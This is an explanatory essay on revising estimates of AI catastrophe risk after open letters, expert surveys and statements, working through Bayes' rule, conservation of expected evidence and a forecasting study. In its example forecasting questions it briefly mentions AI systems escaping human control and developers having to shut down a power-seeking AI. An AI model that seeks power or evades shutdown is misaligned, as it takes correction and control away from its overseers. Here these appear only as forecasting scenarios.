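# How estimates of AI risk should respond to open letters, expert surveys and other small signals

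## What an AI risk estimate is and how evidence changes it

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined AI catastrophe will happen by a stated date, such as "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100". Researchers, company executives and forecasters publish such estimates, often under the half-joking name "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". When a new open letter or expert survey comes out, people who hold an estimate have to decide how much, if at all, to change the estimate.

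The letter or survey is a signal, meaning any new observation that might bear on the estimate. Typical signals are:

- a mass letter, such as the call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023;
- a one-sentence statement, such as the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk of May 2023;
- a resignation, such as that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 in order to speak freely about AI risks, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025);
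- an executive's post, such as "Planning for AGI and Beyond", which Sam Altman of OpenAI published in February 2023;
- a survey, such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which questioned AI experts.

Each of these signals is a fact about what people wrote, signed or gave up. To use one in estimating the probability of catastrophe, an assessor needs a hypothesis precise enough to reason from and a judgement of how much likelier the signal is if that hypothesis is true than if it is false.

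### Event, date and conditions

Many estimates of AI risk are published without specifying which outcome they cover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of every living human, and permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's direction, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous. One person can therefore assign very different probabilities to the two. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes people who give a p(doom) of about 45% when they put extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. Anyone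 who hears only the 45% could easily mistake it for the probability of extinction.

Lists of estimates have the same problem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces estimates of the chance that losing control of superintelligent AI will cause human extinction, including Hinton's 50%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Amodei's range includes harm done by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself. It therefore covers a broader risk than Hinton's figure in that list, and the gap between the two does not measure how far the men disagree.

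The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, points out that with no time limit the probability of human extinction is one, since humanity will not outlast the universe. He assumes people mean something like the next hundred years. But *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a podcast host who apparently means any time in the indefinite future, and a commenter there says most discussions they see deal with ten years or less.

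A risk estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. An assessor may be estimating the risk if companies build superintelligence soon with present techniques, or the risk all things considered, including whatever laws and precautions people adopt in the meantime. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends keeping these apart, because how hard the technical problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions. A person could consistently think the first risk very high and the second fairly low.

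Someone who leaves these things open cannot revise her estimate consistently. If she has extinction in mind in March and disempowerment in June, her figure will change without any new evidence. She also cannot judge how strongly a signal supports a hypothesis, because that requires imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true and asking what she would expect to see there. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, another LessWrong essay, makes this ability the first requirement for revising a belief with explicit probabilities. It is much harder to imagine a future that nobody has seen than a world with a bent coin or a sick patient, because everyone knows what a world with sick patients looks like.

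Careful people find the wording difficult too. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* gives a firsthand account of a forecasting study whose team wanted a broad definition of "existential catastrophe" but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for judging whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. A usable estimate may therefore have to cover less than the assessor worries about. "The probability that AI causes the death of at least 99% of humanity before 2070, given whatever precautions people actually take" leaves out many terrible futures, but it is specific enough for two people to tell whether they are talking about the same thing. Some critics, including the Cosmos Institute in *Not Even Wrong*, doubt that any single number is worth having here, because there is no series of comparable predictions to check it against.

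### Bayes' rule in odds form

An assessor's probability before she sees a signal is her prior, and her probability afterward is her posterior. Bayes' rule relates the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 1 to 9.

The rule also needs the likelihood ratio: how probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, explain the same quantity to doctors as the number of times more likely a patient with a disease is to have a particular test result than a patient without it. Ratios above 1 favour the hypothesis and ratios below 1 count against it. The further the ratio lies from 1, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule then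 takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor puts the risk at 10% and learns of an open letter that is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the risk is real as if it is not (for example, 60% likely rather than 50%). These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Her prior odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.111, and multiplying them by 1.2 gives about 0.133. To convert this to a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds, and 0.133 / 1.133 is about 0.118. The letter raises her estimate from 10% to about 11.8%.

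Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 situations that look to her exactly like the present one. The catastrophe happens in 100 of them. The letter appears in 60 of those 100 and in 450 of the other 900. Since the letter has appeared, she must be in one of those 510 situations, and the catastrophe happens in 60 of them, or 11.8%.

"The risk is real" here means that the catastrophe will happen by the stated date. A letter written today is connected to a catastrophe decades later through present facts, such as how hard advanced systems are to control or how carefully companies work. These facts affect both the chance of catastrophe and how much reason informed people have to sign.

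The size of the change depends on where the assessor starts. With the same invented ratio of 1.2:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0121 | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.133 | 11.8% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 54.5% | 4.5 |

Three people with these priors could agree completely about the letter and still report changes that differ more than twentyfold, so asking what ratio someone gave a signal is more informative than asking how many points their estimate moved.

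For a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the 50% row is close to an example that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes in NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?*. One bag holds 55 caramels and 45 green sweets, and the other holds 45 caramels and 55 red ones. Someone who has forgotten which bag is which draws a caramel from one of them. The likelihood ratio in favour of the bag with more caramels is 55 to 45, or about 1.22, so the probability of holding that bag rises from 50% to 55%.

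The definition of the event affects the ratio as well as the prior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the assessor's 10% comes from AI systems escaping human control and half from people misusing them. Compared with a world that has no catastrophe, the letter is 1.4 times as likely if AI escapes control and no more likely if people misuse it. The ratio for catastrophe as a whole is the average of 1.4 and 1, weighted by the probability of each route, which is again 1.2. (The statistician I. J. Good mentions the general theorem on weighted averages in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979).) If she had defined the event as loss of control alone, she would have started at 5%, used a ratio of 1.4 and ended at about 6.9%. Both calculations are correct, but she can't choose between them until she has decided which event she means.

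The conditions placed on an estimate can have a similar effect. If letters of this kind lead to effective regulation, they will be somewhat more common in the futures that turn out well. That lowers the ratio for an all-things-considered estimate, and could in principle push it below 1. Most of this effect disappears in an estimate that assumes policy stays as it is.

### Log-odds

Multiplying odds becomes tedious when there are many signals, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each signal adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and the amount is the same whatever the prior was.

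Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War, measured evidence this way in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. In an example with made-up statistics, the prior odds that a man died of heart failure are 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans. The fact that he died in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his having a ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour.

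Turing states that the addition works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both among the men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. Letters and surveys often don't meet this condition, because several of them can draw on the same people and arguments.

On this scale the invented letter is worth about 0.8 decibans in every row of the table. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds, which makes the letter worth roughly a quarter of a bit. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive directly. If that is right, a ratio of 1.2 is near the limit of what an assessor could feel, and her sense of whether a letter moved her is a poor guide to how far to change her estimate. She is better off writing down the two probabilities and dividing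 one by the other.

### Strength, prominence and relevance

A signal's likelihood ratio does not measure how much attention the signal gets or how surprising it is. A letter might lead the news for a week even though its organisers would very probably have published it anyway. An assessor might then give it a 95% chance of appearing if the risk is real and 93% if it is not. The ratio is 1.02, which raises a 10% risk estimate to 10.2%. A resignation that nobody foresaw may have had a 1% chance of happening whether or not the risk is real, in which case its ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate should stay the same.

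Ordinary observations, however, can be strong evidence. Deeks and Altman give the example of asking patients how much they have smoked. Among those with obstructive airway disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than forty years, compared with 1.4% of those without it. That ratio of about 20 raises a prior of 10% to 69%. The assessor with the letter also started at 10% but reached only 11.8%.

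A weak signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is almost as likely to appear if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Medical teaching treats such results as minor. Queen's University's *Significant Likelihood Ratio Values*, for example, describes ratios between 1 and 2 as changing a probability to a small and rarely important degree. This is sensible advice for a doctor treating one patient with one test result, but small changes can accumulate in a risk estimate that someone maintains for years.

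An irrelevant signal has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so twelve of them leave a 10% estimate at 10%. Twelve weak signals with a ratio of 1.2, if they really were independent, would multiply the odds by almost nine and raise the estimate to about 50%. Weak signals against the hypothesis also accumulate, and a single one with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 lowers a 10% estimate to about 8.5%. *Update Yourself Incrementally* recommends a small shift for each small piece of evidence, in whichever direction it points. It adds that the expected shifts must balance, so that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

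People sometimes revise an estimate in the wrong direction when they get weak evidence. NHPR reports a 2011 experiment in which Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked participants how likely the Republican Party was to win the US House of Representatives. Some participants first read that a large Colorado newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate. They gave an average rating of 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 from those who did not read it, even though a separate group agreed that the endorsement was weak evidence for a Republican win. The researchers attributed the lower rating to the endorsement drawing attention to one minor reason for expecting a win and away from all the others.

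Apparently favourable news can sometimes justify a lower estimate, though. A job reference that praises only the candidate's handwriting should lower an employer's opinion, because a referee with something better to report would normally have reported it. The likelihood ratio should therefore take account of the whole reference, including what the referee left out. Similarly, an assessor reading a public statement about AI has to ask how likely its writers would be to say exactly this, and nothing stronger, if the risk were real.

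## Deciding in advance what a signal would be worth

The likelihood of a statement is easier to judge before it comes out than after. Once a letter is in the news, people easily persuade themselves that it was bound to appear, or that nobody could have foreseen it. An assessor who judges this beforehand also has to consider what she would conclude if no letter came, which is easy to forget after one appears.

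### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose the assessor, still at 10%, hears that some researchers hope to publish an open letter by the end of the year. She thinks they have a 90% chance of managing it if the risk is real and a 75% chance if it is not. (These numbers are again invented, and estimating real ones requires some thought about why people organise and sign letters.) The likelihood ratio is 90 to 75, or 1.2, so the letter's appearance would raise her estimate to 11.8%, as before. If no letter appears, the ratio is 10 to 25, or 0.4, which would lower her estimate to 4.3%.

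She can also work out how likely she is to see the letter at all. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 76.5%, which leaves 23.5% for its absence. Weighting her two possible future estimates by these chances gives

0.765 × 11.8% + 0.235 × 4.3% = 10%

which is where she started. Expected shifts always balance in this way, a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models find informative questions, derive it in one line. With H for the hypothesis and E for the signal's appearance, the steps are:

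P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The first line is true because the signal either appears or doesn't, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. The proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about AI or the quality of the evidence, so anyone whose estimates break the rule has made a mistake.

In the example, a 76.5% chance of rising 1.8 points balances a 23.5% chance of falling 5.7. The more likely of the two outcomes always brings the smaller change. People call a signal "priced in" when they expected it and their estimate already reflects most of what it shows. Nine of the ten points in the assessor's estimate come from futures in which the letter appears (0.1 × 0.9 is 9%), so she can't learn much from its appearance that she hadn't allowed for. Even if the letter were certain to appear in every dangerous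 future, a 76.5% chance of seeing it would cap her new estimate at 10% divided by 0.765, or about 13%. If she finds herself at 20% after reading it, either the contents surprised her or one of her earlier numbers was wrong.

The likelihood ratio for a letter's appearance doesn't reveal what its absence is worth. All four of these invented letters have a ratio of 1.2:

| Chance of letter if risk is real | Chance if it is not | Overall chance | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
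|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 5.1% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 51% | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 75% | 76.5% | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

The absence of a letter tells an assessor little if the letter was never likely. But if a dangerous world would almost certainly produce a letter, a year without one is good news, and an assessor who overlooks this will drift upward. Say she moves from 10% to 11.8% whenever such a letter appears and stays at 10% whenever it doesn't. If the chance of a letter is 76.5%, her average future estimate is about 11.4%, which means she is planning to become more worried whatever the facts are.

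She can also adjust for the letter gradually, before it is published. If she hears in November that a draft is circulating, she might raise her estimate of the chance that it will be published to 95%. Assuming the rumour affects her estimate of the risk only by making the letter more likely, that estimate becomes 0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 4.3%, or 11.4%. Publication then adds only 0.4 percentage points, so someone who watched her only on that day would think she had ignored the letter.

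### How far anyone should expect to move

The same averaging limits how much an assessor can expect her estimate to rise over many years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores the consequences in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He wrote it after GPT-4 came out, when he saw people who had not worried about AI start to worry once they tried the model. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprised them. But Carlsmith thought people could already predict that AI would get much better, and should worry accordingly without waiting to see the better systems up close.

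In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith suspects that many people skip this calculation and say 10%, based on how they feel about current AI. Or they do the calculation, but the future model feels so remote that they put the risk at only 20% if it is scary smart, which gives 18% overall. In either case, they jump to 50% when the model comes out and is scary smart.

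Such a person could predictably lose money. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. While her estimate is 20%, she would happily agree to sell the ticket for $30 on condition that GPT-6 turns out scary smart. By the time the sale goes through, she thinks the ticket is worth $50.

Carlsmith's general limit is that nobody should assign more than a 1/x chance to their probability ever rising x-fold. An assessor at 10% should assign at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 20%, and at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%. Suppose she will stop revising the first time she reaches 20%. If she had a 60% chance of getting there, her average final estimate would be at least 12%, even if she fell to zero in every other case, but it should equal her current 10%.

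Falls in the estimate are much less restricted than rises. The assessor can apply the same limit to the chance of no catastrophe, which she puts at 90%. Her risk estimate falls to 1% if that 90% becomes 99%, a rise of only a tenth, so she can consistently give up to a 91% chance to this happening one day. For people almost certain of doom, falls are more restricted than rises. As Carlsmith points out, anyone at 99.99% has to give less than a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

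The limit matters most for people who hold a low estimate and are waiting for a respectable signal before they raise it. Carlsmith imagines one who used to say "until I see the experts worrying, I'm at less than 1%", and asks how likely that person thought it was that experts would worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person was at 0.5% and would have moved to 5% on seeing hundreds of experts sign a warning. He must then have given such a warning at most a 10% chance, because a 10% chance of being at 5% already contributes the whole 0.5%. If he thought it fairly likely that experts would start to worry, he should have started higher or planned to move less. The same argument applies to expert support that hasn't arrived yet. Carlsmith also considers someone who puts doom below one in a thousand until there is a paper in *Nature*. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and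 would take that person above 1%, his current estimate is too low.

A very low estimate of AI risk is consistent with only a tiny chance of later seeing evidence that raises it substantially. Carlsmith cites a figure of one in five million from David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk. Anyone who accepts that figure can allow at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%. Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and he isn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.

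Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced, agentic AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would imply. Soon afterward he more than doubled his 5% estimate, though by his own limit he should have considered such an increase less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might have justified the change, but he favours the explanation that he had been wrong.

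The limit can show an assessor that her current numbers are inconsistent, but she shouldn't keep an old number just to look consistent. If someone whose estimate is one in five million comes to think that 20% is right, Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and move to 20%. He also doubts that people have worked-out expectations about very small probabilities. In a dialogue he invents, a man pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40. Formally, the man should have thought such a large revision almost impossible, but he had no settled number to begin with.

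### When the direction of a change is predictable

A rational person can sometimes predict whether her probability will rise or fall, even though some people think conservation of expected evidence rules this out. They argue that if she could predict the change, she would already have made it. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone who is about to open the newspaper and is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election. She is also 99% sure that her probability is about to rise to 100%. She can't make the change early, because there is a 1% chance that her probability will fall to zero instead, and the two possibilities average out to 99%.

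The letter works the same way, since the assessor knows her estimate will probably rise. The rule fixes the average of her future estimates, but not how often they will be higher or lower. When the distribution is skewed, a likely small move in one direction balances an unlikely large one in the other. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* notes that Gregory Lewis discusses this at length.

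Skew is common. An estimate with a deadline usually has it, because each year that passes without the event leaves less time for it to happen. If an assessor spread a 10% risk evenly over the next fifty years, and learned only that the catastrophe hadn't happened yet, her estimate would be 9.8% after one year and 8.1% after ten. (The even spread is only for illustration. Anyone who expects the danger to come from much more advanced systems should lower their estimate less for quiet years now.) More generally, people who think something is unlikely should usually expect to find it less likely as they learn more, because they think it is probably false and expect most evidence to reflect that. Carlsmith concludes that someone with a low estimate who keeps getting more worried has reason to doubt that estimate.

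But there are exceptions, and he thinks they include some reasonable views of AI risk. He credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat passenger who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 8%. But she is 80% sure that in a mile she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10%, even though she also expects to survive. Otherwise, it will fall to zero.

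Someone who thinks that people will probably build human-level AI, and that it will probably turn out fine, is in a similar position. She should expect to get more worried as the technology approaches and the reassuring sign fails to appear. But the missing sign justifies only a limited increase in worry. It takes the passenger from 8% to 10%, so if she finds herself at 50%, she needs other evidence to explain it.

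Some people who follow AI risk advise anyone whose estimate has crept upward for years to notice the trend and "just update all the way". The LessWrong essay describes a model in which this would be a mistake. In the model, either AI causes a catastrophe or someone, at some unpredictable moment, works out how to make it safe. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one and so raises the risk slightly, while a well-proven solution would lower it sharply. A consistent person's estimate would therefore climb steadily for as long as no solution was found. Jumping to the end of the climb would ignore the chance of a solution.

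Jumping ahead can also look wise for a long time. Imagine ten unrelated events that each have a 90% chance of happening. One forecaster says 90% for all of them and another says 99%. In a typical run nine happen, and each time the first forecaster's probability moves toward the second's. But the second forecaster's error on the event that doesn't happen is so large that his average squared error is higher, about 0.098 against 0.090.

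Sometimes updating all the way is right. If someone's estimate was low only because of an obstacle to dangerous AI, and the obstacle turns out not to exist, he should move at once to wherever his other beliefs put him. A steady trend in his estimates can also mean that he has already moved too far. A commenter on the essay describes someone who moves a little each time he hears that another person has been convinced of a claim, although those people may all be relying on the same evidence. He should reverse some of those moves. An onlooker who sees only the trend can't tell these cases apart, and the total size of the changes over a long record is a better test than their direction.

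### Writing the forecasts down

An assessor can apply this by choosing a period, say the next year, and listing the signals she might see in it. For each one, she writes down the chance that it will appear and her estimate of the risk if it does and if it doesn't. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the chances that the signal will and won't appear, has to match her estimate today. If it doesn't, she changes whichever number she trusts least.

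*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2023 inspired by Carlsmith's essay, attempts this exercise. Its writer gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt responsible scaling policies (commitments about what precautions a company will take as its models become more capable) by the end of 2024. If they didn't, he would make a "medium update" toward worry. He also expected between three and ten significant advances in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said he would update substantially if there were more than ten and moderately if there were fewer than three.

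His treatment of election interference shows how useful it can be to think ahead. He put a 65% chance on significant AI-enabled interference in the 2024 US elections and decided that it should hardly change his estimate of AI risk, even though it would certainly make headlines. The motive and the technology already existed, so he would learn little about how AI was developing from whether anyone used it. He made an exception for any policy change that followed.

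The weakness of the list is that most of its updates are in words, and nobody can average a "medium update". With figures, the assessor needs only one of the two conditional estimates for each signal, because the rule supplies the other. Suppose she is at 10%, gives the scaling policies a 70% chance and thinks that their adoption would bring her down to 9%. Then their absence has to take her up to 12.3%. If that seems far too large a reaction to two missing documents, she has overrated how reassuring the documents would be. (Only the 70% is the writer's figure, and the rest are invented.)

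He wrote that he had doubts about the exercise, because it is hard to know now what a future event should mean and because committing himself might make it harder to change his mind properly later. The second worry has a partial answer, which is that a conditional estimate covers only the signal as she described it in advance. If the real signal contains more, the extra content is new evidence. For example, a letter that she expected to be vague might include unpublished test results.

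An assessor who expects to be shaken by some event also has to decide whether it would be evidence or only frightening. Carlsmith mentions a person with a fear of flying, who knows that once he is on the plane he will think a crash much more likely. That person shouldn't raise his estimate now to match. For AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, since that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

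### Which signals are worth forecasting

Finding informative signals is harder than listing them, even with help from AI. Dai and colleagues gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, a model had to propose a smaller question that would be settled within a 30-day window. The researchers measured how much the odds on the main question changed around the time the smaller one was settled. The best model only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times.

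*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a study for the Forecasting Research Institute that looked for signals of AI risk from May 2022 to October 2023. It began with interviews of 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewers then asked which plausible events, usually at three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, would change that probability and by how much. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

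Eight superforecasters, whose estimates of the extinction risk averaged 0.25%, spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each of thirteen shortlisted questions. Eleven experts, whose estimates averaged about 17%, each answered three or six questions from the same list. For each question, people gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The survey software checked that the product of the two did not exceed their overall estimate, the same cap that kept the expected letter below 13%. Forecasters often failed this check at first.

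McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100% means the answer would settle the matter. The score depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change the estimate. The letter with chances of 90% and 75% scores about 2%, the one with 60% and 50% scores about 0.6%, and the one with 6% and 5% scores 0.03%, although all three have the same likelihood ratio.

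These are some of the average scores, including one for a popular question from an existing forecasting site:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, votes, movement, internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
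| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think small groups will be able to afford an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
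| The US public considers AI a bigger existential risk than climate change | 2028 | 0.1% | not asked |

The superforecasters mostly looked for actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether alignment had succeeded. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high with the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites did.

The ranking is shaky. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and one person's answers could decide where a question ranked. The superforecasters' second-highest score, for AI shutting people out of ordinary life, came mainly from a respondent who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise his estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That gave him a score of 25%, whereas his answers to the same question in the quick round had produced a score of 1.8%. Across all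 the 2030 questions, people's answers in the quick round barely correlated with their answers two months later. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that researchers know little about the accuracy of conditional forecasts. The study is better evidence that people can carry out the procedure than that any particular event deserves its score.

In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-scoring events. Their estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times if none did, so they were treating an uneventful few decades as strong evidence of safety. By then two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't say whether events or the exercise itself had caused this. Under Carlsmith's limit,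 each person has at most a one in four chance of such a rise, so two out of seven isn't alarming. Anyone can make similar forecasts in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series with the extinction question and four of the most informative events.

The change in American public opinion is the event in the table most like an open letter, and the superforecasters thought it would remove about a tenth of one percent of their uncertainty. The assessor's letter would remove 2%, which is more than they expected from developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI. The superforecasters were a small and sceptical group, and she may have good reasons to disagree with them, but she should still look again at the 90% and the 75%.

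## Weighing an open letter or a public statement

An open letter shows who was willing to sign it. To use it in estimating the chance of catastrophe, an assessor also has to judge how much more likely these people are to be worried if the risk is real than if it isn't, and how much more likely worried people are to sign than unworried people. If the probabilities in either comparison are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1, however famous the signatories are.

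Five questions settle most of this:

1. What does the text assert: a risk, a priority or a demand for some policy?
2. Whom did the organisers ask, and who refused?
3. What did signing cost the signatories, or gain them?
4. What do they know that outsiders don't?
5. Does an organisation exist to produce letters like this one?

The order saves work because a text that has little to do with the assessor's hypothesis will have a ratio near 1 whatever the other answers are.

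### What the text asserts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) demands a pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its reasons range from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation, so people could sign it without expecting a catastrophe. People who did expect one could still refuse to sign because they thought the pause implausible, as TIME reports many critics did. A signature therefore combines an opinion about the danger with an opinion about the remedy, and the assessor needs only the first.

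The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* comes closer to her hypothesis. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it gives no probability, and someone who put the risk at 1% could sincerely sign it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the signatories had agreed to, so the assessor should work from the text they signed.

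In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another demand, for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The accompanying paragraph, which a blog reposted as *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction, and again a signatory might hold any one of them.

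"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is milder. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a request for the option to slow down, as some signatories pointed out. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the public list from the day of publication, reproduces the comments that 70 signatories left. Their views differ, though each counts as one signature. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather people planned it in advance than improvised it in a crisis. Elizabeth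 Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, calls building smarter-than-human systems without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

Such a mild request from a thousand insiders probably shouldn't lower an assessor's estimate of the risk much, if at all, even though it could suggest that the signatories aren't very worried. Organisers who want many names choose weak wording whether or not the risk is real, because stronger wording would lose them signatories.

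Executives' essays should be read the same way. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long warning about AI dangers, includes the caveat "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which readers may forget by the end. Since Amodei gives no number, someone who raises her estimate because of the essay should be able to name the argument in it that changed her mind.

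### Who was asked and who refused

A list of signatories leaves out everyone who declined. Five hundred signatures would show broad agreement if six hundred people were invited, but agreement from only a small minority if fifty thousand were. The list could look the same in either case, and organisers rarely publish the number of invitations.

Organizers of open letters sometimes disclose how they chose people. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. Pranksters added false names after the text leaked early, and some real signatories hedged their support. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Nine days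 after the letter's date, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. These counts are more useful than the total, but they don't show what share of each group signed.

The superintelligence statement has many more signatories. It had over 50,000 soon after its launch, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute's own page shows 134,015. Anyone could sign, so the total mostly measures publicity and time. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the prominent signatories. Their names show that the concern crosses political lines, but not that it is correct. The assessor can learn more from the signatories the Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions who are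 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, because they asked for a ban on something their employers are trying to build.

The Center for AI Safety verified each signatory of its statement by email or personal contact, and published only names that met a bar it had set. The published signatories are therefore unusually eminent, and the list can't show how many ordinary researchers agreed. The absence of Meta's leaders is informative, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did executives at Microsoft and Google.

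At launch, "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The count rose afterwards, and Willison quotes 1,324. Anthropic supplied almost half of the original names, although Google is a far larger company. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to join a company known for that concern, so an assessor learns less from the Anthropic signatures than they would from the same number from Google or Meta.

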